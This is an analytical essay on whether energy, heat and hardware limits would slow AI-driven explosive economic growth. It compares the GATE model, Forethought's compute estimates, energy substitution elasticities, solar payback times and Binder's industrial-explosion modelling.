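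Q is the amount of computation that all existing hardware could do in a year. When Q is small, nearly all of it is usable, but when Q equals the ceiling, only half is usable. Usable compute never quite reaches the ceiling, however much hardware people add.

| Hardware, as a multiple of the ceiling | Share of total capacity that is usable | Share of the next chip's capacity that is usable |
|---|---|---|
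| 0.01 | 99 percent | 98 percent |
| 0.1 | 91 percent | 83 percent |
| 1 | 50 percent | 25 percent |
| 10 | 9 percent | 0.8 percent |

The right-hand column matters most to an investor. Once hardware equals the ceiling, a new chip adds only a quarter of its capacity to usable compute, so investment would slow well before the total levelled off. The formula is a smooth stand-in for whatever would discourage people from overheating the planet, and no physical process makes chips fail in this pattern.

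The simulations begin ten orders of magnitude below the ceiling. The best chips that *GATE* allows do 10²³ FLOP a year per dollar of their price, so enough chips to reach the ceiling would cost $2 quadrillion. Chips in the model wear out at 30 percent a year, so replacements alone would cost $600 trillion a year. If the world spent a fifth of its output on replacements, output would have to be about 27 times *GATE*'s starting value of $110 trillion.

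By then AI would probably have automated every task. *GATE* assumes that the hardest tasks need 10²⁴ FLOP a year per digital worker, so its ceiling allows 2 × 10¹⁴ such workers even without better software. That is more than 50,000 times the human labour force.

The model's best-known results come long before computation reaches the ceiling. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year once it can do 50 to 70 percent. Raising the ceiling would hardly change those figures, but lowering it to the bottom of *GATE*'s range might. At that level, 8.6 × 10³⁴ FLOP a year, computation supports the equivalent of only 86 billion workers on the hardest tasks, or 24 times the labour force.

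Other limits in *GATE* take effect sooner. The model slows progress in chips and software as they approach their maximum, in proportion to the share of the possible orders of magnitude they have already gained. By default, software can improve at most 10,000-fold, so after a 100-fold improvement, which is two of the four possible orders of magnitude, it advances at half the speed it otherwise would.

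*GATE* is not a good guide to dates. Its default run has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI warns users that the model's quantitative predictions are unreliable. The general pattern is more reliable. Potlogea and Ho added investor uncertainty, workers who can't change jobs and companies that capture only part of the value of their research to the model. Growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it still became explosive around full automation.

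### Forethought's 23 orders of magnitude

Forethought combined its separate limits to estimate how far effective compute could rise if AI systems took over improving software, designing chips and building them. The gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add: 12 from software, 6 from chip technology, and 5 from making more chips and powering them with sunlight on Earth. Collecting all the Sun's energy would add 9 more.

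| What AI improves | Forethought's total | Total with *GATE*'s default for software |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 12 | 4 |
| Software and chip technology | 18 | 10 |
| Software, chips and chip production on Earth | 23 | 15 |
| The same, with all the Sun's energy | 32 | 24 |

The software figure is the largest part of the Earth total and has the weakest support. Forethought compares the about 10²⁴ FLOP that a human brain does over a lifetime of learning with 10²⁹ FLOP, its 2025 projection for training GPT-6. It treats the difference of five orders of magnitude as computation that better software could save.

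The saving of 5 orders of magnitude depends on a model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP being about as capable as a person. If a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, EPRI's estimate for Grok 3, were already as capable, the saving would be 2.6 orders. The human figure is also uncertain by two orders in either direction, based on Carlsmith's range for the brain's computation.

Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because human learning is far from ideal. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of their learning material is poor, and brains had to evolve for survival as well as thinking. These are good reasons to expect software could learn more efficiently than people, but they don't show by how much. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, and Forethought uses the midpoint, 12.

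*GATE*'s appendix gives three arguments about the same quantity, and two of them produce results close to Forethought's number. One compares a human's 10²⁴ FLOP with an estimate that training human-level AI would take 10³⁶ FLOP, which is 12 orders of magnitude more. This argument depends on the brain in the same way as Forethought's, so it is hardly independent support.

By another estimate, training a model to recognise a thousand kinds of object could take as little as 10¹¹ FLOP, about ten orders of magnitude less than a leading model used. But the calculation assumes the model sees only one picture of each kind, and nobody has shown that a model could learn to recognise them accurately from so few.

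*GATE*'s remaining argument uses the historical trend. Algorithms have improved by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly four orders since 2014, and *GATE* considers another four more likely than not. This is the only argument based on measured progress, and the only one that matches *GATE*'s default. At the historical pace, 12 orders would take 30 years, though AI researchers might work faster. Four orders is therefore better supported than 12, which is possible but speculative.

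Forethought derives the 12 orders of magnitude from the computation needed to train a model, and they can't carry over in full to the computation needed to run one. If running a brain-equivalent took 10¹² times less computation, it would need only 1,000 operations a second, fewer than the 5,000 additions a second that ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945, could do. Forethought's total is therefore not a guide to how many AI workers the Earth could support. It is better used as a rough measure of how much more training future models could receive, and Forethought calls the essay a "rough research note".

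### Compute and capability

Even an accurate ceiling on effective compute wouldn't give a ceiling on what AI can do. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly would play no better with a trillion times more computation. In other fields, AI might run short of data or have to wait for experiments. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that some systems are too chaotic for any reasoner to predict. He also notes that much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off on problems without such checks. Even unlimited effective compute would not necessarily make an AI trained this way better than a person at everything.

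AI can also keep becoming more capable after computation stops growing, as long as algorithms improve. *GATE* accounts for part of this by letting better software reduce the computation each digital worker needs, but it measures those workers in human equivalents. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, objected that its assumptions in effect ignore superhuman performance. If one AI could make discoveries that no number of human-level workers could, the economy might grow faster than *GATE* predicts with the same compute.

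*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the capability that software makes possible from the capability that hardware can run. In its illustration, superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI, and effective physical compute grows at a continuous rate of 25 percent a year. If there were just enough compute for human-level AI when the software was ready, there would not be enough for superintelligence until 18 years later, however quickly its software improved. With eight times as much compute at the start, the delay would be 10 years.

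*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses limits on power, cooling and memory to cap how fast capability itself can grow. It proves that, under its assumptions, capability never becomes infinite in a finite time. This is a weak guarantee, because an economy growing by 30 percent a year forever wouldn't become infinite in a finite time either. The proof also assumes a fixed relationship between energy and improvement, which a better algorithm could change.

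### Whether distance is the right thing to measure

One objection to this argument is that a distant limit does not show how fast AI will improve. AI could have room for 23 orders of magnitude of improvement and still take centuries to achieve it. Ord therefore separates limits on how far AI can improve from limits on how fast. Each round of AI improving AI takes time, from seconds for rewriting the software around a model to decades for replacing today's chip-making machines. If the rounds can't become shorter than some minimum, growth may settle at a steady exponential rate long before AI approaches any ceiling.

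Erdil and Besiroglu accept that resource limits must stop growth eventually, but they argue that what matters is whether the limits would do so "quickly enough to preclude explosive growth". They point out how far away physical limits are only to answer people who cite those limits to rule out explosive growth. They consider regulation, slow automation and shortages of energy, land and capital separately, and rate most of these as more likely obstacles than physics. They think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all jobs. Their reply is fair, but the distance to physical limits only removes one objection to explosive growth and is not evidence that it will happen.

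Another objection is that trillions of AI workers might not have enough useful work to do. Doubling the human population also doubles the number of people to feed and house, but doubling the number of AI workers raises output only if the existing people want more or better goods. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that this makes explosive growth harder, especially if AI doesn't speed up research. But they argue that bringing everyone up to the living standards of the richest people in their own country would raise output by orders of magnitude with existing technology.

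In their own model of bottlenecks, extra AI workers could stop adding to output before energy limits growth. Suppose that AI does 90 percent of tasks in unlimited quantities, people do the other 10 percent, and the two kinds of work are moderately hard to substitute for each other. Output then rises 100-fold and stops, however many more AI workers there are. Growing at 30 percent a year, the economy would reach that level in about 18 years. If energy use also rose 100-fold, it would equal only about 1 percent of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

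## Whether the pace of building energy supply would slow explosive growth

Energy use could grow thousands of times over before reaching physical limits, but only as fast as new supply can be built. The world's electricity consumption is growing by less than 4 percent a year, while explosive growth means output rising by 30 percent a year. How much that gap matters depends on how well an economy can manage without extra energy and how fast automated factories could add to the supply.

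### Energy as an input that is hard to replace

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of zero, production follows a fixed recipe, and extra machines are useless without extra energy. At an elasticity of one, businesses adjust so that energy's share of costs stays the same whatever its price. Economists often use this formula, in which the elasticity is constant:

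output = [a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × X^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

E is energy, X is all other inputs, a is energy's weight (its share of costs at the start) and σ is the elasticity. Energy, other inputs and output all start at 1. If energy stays fixed while everything else grows without limit, and σ is below 1, output can never exceed:

(1 ÷ a)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

With a weight of 5 percent, output can rise 20-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, but only about twofold at 0.2.

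If energy grows too, output keeps rising, but its growth rate eventually falls to that of energy. The last two columns of the table assume that energy grows by 4 percent a year and everything else by 30 percent.

| Elasticity | Largest rise in output with fixed energy | Years until output growth falls to 16 percent | Rise in output by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 160,000-fold | 53 | 79,000-fold |
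| 0.5 | 20-fold | 13 | 17-fold |
| 0.2 | 2.1-fold | 3 | 2-fold |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the economy would become 17 times larger before slow growth in energy supply roughly halved its growth rate. At 0.2, the boom would be mostly over in three years, but by then the price of energy relative to other goods would have risen 18-fold. At such prices, investors would be unlikely to keep expanding energy supply by only 4 percent a year while expanding everything else by 30 percent.

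Some economists argue that "weak links", essential tasks that are hard to speed up, can limit growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* summarises a 2018 model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which growth stays limited for this reason even though AI automates nearly everything. Energy is a weak link only if AI can't speed up its production.

### How easily economies have replaced energy

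In the short run, economies barely substitute capital and labour for energy. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, found a very low elasticity of substitution between energy and the combination of capital and labour in the United States. In an earlier version of the paper, they called it "near Leontief", meaning that production uses these inputs in almost fixed proportions.

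Businesses can substitute away from energy much more easily in the long run than in the short run. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, for example, American businesses began developing technology that saved energy. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), which presents a global model by the same economists, combines low short-run substitution with fairly stable cost shares over longer periods. An elasticity of substitution of about one would produce stable cost shares, and at that elasticity a fixed energy supply would slow growth but never cap output.

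Casey (2017) explains both findings with a "putty-clay" model. A company can choose how much energy a machine will use before building it, as if shaping putty, but afterward the machine's energy use is fixed, like baked clay. Explosive growth would make the long run arrive sooner, because if the stock of machines grew by 30 percent a year, half of them would be less than three years old. But engineers would still need time to invent designs that use less energy.

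These estimates are a weak guide to an AI economy. They come mostly from data on fossil fuels, and from price changes far smaller than a hundredfold increase in machines would cause. Estimates for other inputs would not settle the question either. *Explosive growth from AI automation* cites a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States. If those values applied to energy with a 5 percent weight, fixed energy would cap output at between 12 times and 500 million times its present level.

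### The fastest that supply has grown

World solar output grew by nearly 30 percent in 2025, to about 2,700 TWh, but solar still supplies less than a tenth of the world's electricity. If it kept growing by 28 percent a year while other sources stayed level, it would supply half of the total in about ten years, and total supply would then be growing by 14 percent a year.

Among large countries, China has come closest to expanding its whole supply at that rate. Its electricity generation grew by about 12 percent a year between 2000 and 2010, and by about 15 percent in the best year. The Chinese economy grew at similar rates. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that explosive growth would need only twice China's best rate, and that AI would be helping to build the factories. This is a fair reply to the objection that 30 percent is physically absurd, but China was catching up with richer countries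 and could buy machines from them, while a world economy growing that fast would have to make all of its own.

Another way to estimate the maximum is from the energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce as much energy as people used to make it. If all the energy went into making more of the same source, the fastest continuous growth rate would be:

growth rate = 1 ÷ energy payback time

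Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates 1.57 years for solar electricity when it counts the energy used by every supplier. That would allow solar to grow by up to 90 percent a year if all its output went into expansion. Growing by 30 percent a year would take 41 percent of its output, leaving 59 percent for everything else.

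### Building power stations with robots

Damon Binder, who wrote that series and is a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes the most detailed case that energy would delay explosive growth but not prevent it. His *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. It treats the tables as fixed recipes, so one input can't replace another (the elasticity of substitution is zero). Growth is still fast because the modelled economy builds power stations along with everything else. If robots and AI did all the work using 2017 production methods, output could double about once a year.

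Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how the choice of energy source changes the result, assuming that factories run around the clock, all output goes into expansion and construction takes no time.

| Energy supply | Fastest growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's mix, mostly fossil fuels | 120 percent | 11 months |
| Today's mix, with oil and gas five times as costly to extract | 79 percent | 14 months |
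| Nuclear, at projected 2030 costs | 65 percent | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 57 percent | 18 months |

In this model, energy supply slows growth substantially but doesn't stop it. In Part 4, which also removes offices and other capital that only human workers need, the economy could grow by 216 percent a year on today's energy mix but only 62 percent on solar. If energy were free, growth could reach about 350 percent, and the industries that make steel and machine tools would then limit it.

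The growth rates in Part 1's summary are higher than its solar figures imply. The summary allows for cleaner energy and poorer ores by doubling the capital that mines and wells need, which lowers growth from 120 percent to 101 percent. Construction delays lower it to 80 percent, and letting people consume part of the output lowers it to 38 percent. Reducing the solar economy's growth by the same proportions for delays and consumption leaves about 23 percent a year. That would be faster than any large economy has ever grown, but below the usual 30 percent threshold for explosive growth.

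The true figure for solar could be even lower. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader objected that four hours of batteries could not make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed. Cheaper panels and batteries would raise the figure.

The starting point also matters, because today's economy has few factories that build factories. Binder modelled the change from the present economy and found that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. The first doubling means growth of 19 percent a year, somewhat above China's record. That would add about 600 gigawatts of average power in the first year, five times what the IEA expects the world to add each year until 2030. Six months of growth at that rate would be enough to supply the running example. If solar provided all the first year's growth, builders would need about six times as many panels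 as they installed in 2025. Even in Binder's model, electricity would probably grow too slowly at first for the whole economy to expand by 30 percent a year, unless businesses found ways to use less of it.

According to a forum post introducing Moorhouse (2026), an interview with Binder, these analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The calculation does assume machines that can do every job, and its growth rates are maximums. It is a reply to the claim that physical production can't grow so fast, but not to doubts that anyone will build such machines.

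### Panels that last a year

Most of the material in a solar panel is there to make it last for decades. An economy that doubled every few months could use flimsier panels, because new ones would soon outnumber the old. In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a plastic film that workers would roll out across the ground and pin down with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, takes 4.08 megajoules to make and supplies an average of 40 watts:

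4,080,000 J ÷ 40 W ≈ 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours

Adding storage, power converters and 1,000 kilometres of transmission line raises the energy payback time to about ten days. Including the energy needed to build the factories and the time materials spend in production gives a minimum doubling time of 16 days. Long transport delays could increase this to about a month.

The panels don't last long, but if the economy stopped growing, replacing the whole system every year would take only about 3 percent of its output. The more serious doubts are about technology. The panels use perovskites, light-absorbing crystals that manufacturers don't yet use at this scale. The batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, but researchers have only shown that it works for hundreds of hours. Binder also used an AI model to estimate how light each factory could be. The delivery fleet in the design would pay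 back its energy 19 times faster than today's trucking industry does.

The design therefore shows that the physics of solar power allows doubling in weeks. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips might limit economic growth before energy does, because they need longer supply chains.

### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* divides the growth of an automated economy into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, with a twofold gain from better workers, threefold from better-run companies and twofold from people moving into manual jobs. In the second stage, robots run the factories and build more robots. The third uses molecular-scale machines.

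Forethought uses two methods to estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. The first is based on American manufacturers, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, the sector produces value equal to its capital in about two years, and AI management could shorten that time. The second is based on how quickly a robot could earn back its cost by doing a skilled worker's job, which is about five months. Forethought lengthens this to about a year because wages would fall as robots multiplied and robot builders would need more factories.

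Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Based on the history of other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and so on. Any number of doublings would then fit within six years, so the pattern would have to break at some point. Forethought suggests doubling times could fall to days or weeks, based partly on fruit fly populations, which can double in days, and rat populations, which take about six weeks.

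This estimate uses energy only to limit the final number of robots. Forethought assumes that each robot uses 100 watts, like a human body, so 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion of them. Binder allows 1 kilowatt per robot, which would make the number ten times smaller. Neither figure would limit growth in the early years. At 1 kilowatt each, the running example's 326 gigawatts could run 326 million robots, and 100,000 robots doubling every year would take almost 12 years to reach that number. Long before then, the mines, smelters and factories that supplied the robots would need much more power than the robots would, and Forethought doesn't calculate how fast the power supply could grow.

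Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls biological doubling times weak evidence, because nobody knows whether the comparison holds for machines. It argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but not about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It proposes choosing one technology, stating what the AI workers can do, and estimating how long they would take to build it. Epoch AI could think of only one public example of this approach, Binder's solar design.

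### Delays, ores and experiments

The opposing view is that an economy has to wait for many things that intelligence can't speed up. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* estimates a 40 percent chance that a new bottleneck would appear before growth sped up tenfold. The estimate is based on the roughly 30-fold speedup in economic growth since the agricultural era, during which one new bottleneck, slow population growth, appeared. One past case is very little evidence, and after considering energy, land and capital directly, the paper concludes that they are unlikely to block explosive growth.

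Construction time has the clearest effect. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that if materials for buildings waited an average of two years before coming into use, the maximum growth rate would fall from 120 percent a year to 63 percent. Part 3 uses a separate delay for each industry, which makes little difference. Two years looks cautious for factories, since Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but less cautious for power supply. Some power equipment and grid connections now take up to six years, which would mean an average wait of about three years if builders spent the money evenly over that time. Part of that wait is time people spend on permits, which robots couldn't shorten.

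Poorer ores would slow growth less. Copper is the hardest case Binder examines, because most of the copper people have ever mined is still in use. Doubling the economy's stock of equipment would therefore mean mining as much again, which would lower the copper content of typical ore from about 0.5 percent to 0.37 percent. In an economy ten times larger, it would fall to about 0.15 percent. Below roughly 0.1 percent, copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times more energy. However, aluminium is far more abundant and could replace copper in most electrical equipment.

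Oil would run short sooner, according to Binder, because building an economy four times the size of today's with present methods would use up most of the world's reserves. A commenter replied that companies already turn coal and gas into liquid fuel. Relying on such fuel would keep vehicles running but add to carbon emissions, and avoiding those emissions is the reason to build solar power instead, even though it is slower.

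Experiments cause a different kind of delay. Binder replies that the yearly doubling assumes no research, which is true of the calculation with 2017 methods but not of the plastic panels. Engineers who wanted to know whether the battery catalyst lasted a year would have to wait a year or trust a faster test that might miss a problem. Faster thinking would help them choose better candidates but wouldn't make the catalyst age faster.

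### Whether chips run short before energy

Chips are scarcer than energy today. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* expected this to continue and thought advanced chip factories would be the main obstacle to doubling the world's physical capital every year. The commenter added that the shortage might come after the fourth doubling instead of the first, because the industry is so complex and its lead times are so long.

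Binder answers that chips are a small part of an automated economy. Data centres would make up about 0.5 percent of its output, and robot manufacturing 1.4 percent. The industry could start building early to make up for long lead times. Even if robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much computation, maximum growth would fall only from 120 percent to 58 percent a year. Binder concedes that growth could slow substantially if AI needed 1,000 times as much computation, and that the tables might not show a chip shortage because they count chips within a broader industry.

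By this accounting, chip production is far easier to expand than power supply. The computing industry could produce enough to replace its own capital in about ten days, compared with 1.57 years for solar electricity. But the tables are in dollars, and paying more doesn't always get a buyer a chip-making machine sooner. The ten-day figure is therefore weak evidence about the first few years of growth, when a handful of specialised suppliers would determine how fast chip production could expand.

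*GATE* takes the opposite view from Binder and makes computing hardware harder to expand than other capital. It does this with adjustment costs, which raise the price of growing quickly. The average cost of new computing hardware, as a multiple of its normal price, is:

[(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ × a × x)

Here x is the hardware added in a year as a share of the existing stock, a sets how soon costs begin to rise, and χ sets how steeply they rise. *GATE* considers values of χ above 2 for computing. For other capital, the cost is 1 + a × x ÷ 2. The table uses a = 1 year for both kinds of capital and χ = 3, chosen for illustration.

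| Added in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Cost of computing hardware | Cost of other capital |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 1.3 times normal | 1.15 times normal |
| 100 percent | 2.3 times normal | 1.5 times normal |
| 300 percent | 7 times normal | 2.5 times normal |

*GATE* supports the steeper curve by noting that chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years to build. Power projects can take longer, but *GATE* groups power stations with other capital, which it treats as cheaper to expand quickly. Its simulations may therefore understate the extent to which energy would slow growth.

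Most likely, chips will limit AI first and electricity will limit the wider economy later. Making more chips would relieve the chip shortage within a few years but worsen the electricity shortage. AI that needed much less computation per task would also relieve the chip shortage, but smelters and factories would still need electricity.

### Models with and without energy

Most growth models used in this debate don't include energy. The standard model that Asterisk's *The Great Inflection* describes has capital, labour and ideas as its inputs. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats machines and intelligence as hard to substitute for each other, so a shortage of machines can hold back the economy even when AI is abundant. But it groups power stations with other capital, so it can't show what happens if they grow more slowly than the rest.

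The economists Trammell and Korinek also expect self-reproducing machines to raise growth dramatically, and they find that the effect on wages depends partly on how important natural resources are.

*GATE* includes a fixed input that can represent land or natural resources, but with an elasticity of substitution of one. If that input had a 5 percent weight, it would lower growth from 30 percent a year to 28 percent and never cap output. If the elasticity were 0.5 instead, the input would cap output at 20 times its starting level. The elasticity therefore matters more than the weight, and users of *GATE* can't vary it for this input.

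| Model | How it treats energy | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model in Asterisk | Leaves it out | None |
| *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* | Part of capital in general | Only through a shortage of all capital |
| *GATE* | Heat limit on computing, and an optional fixed input | Small until computing nears the heat limit |
| Jafari and colleagues | A separate stock of power that investors build | Slow building can limit AI's improvement |
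| Hassler and colleagues | A scarce fuel, hard to replace at first | Strong at first, weaker as technology adapts |
| Binder | Separate industries with fixed recipes | Maximum falls from 120 to 57 percent a year on solar |

Jafari and colleagues come closest to treating energy as an investment. In their model, companies divide their capital between chips, power, data and safety, and power capacity grows with the money spent on it. But the model is abstract and gives no dates or growth rates for real power stations.

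Binder's model is the only one in the table that quantifies how fast an automated economy could build its own power supply. Its fixed recipes leave out the energy-saving designs that American businesses developed after the 1970s, so it may overstate how much a slow power supply would hold back growth. It also assumes that builders can get permits and grid connections as fast as they can build, which biases it toward understating that effect.
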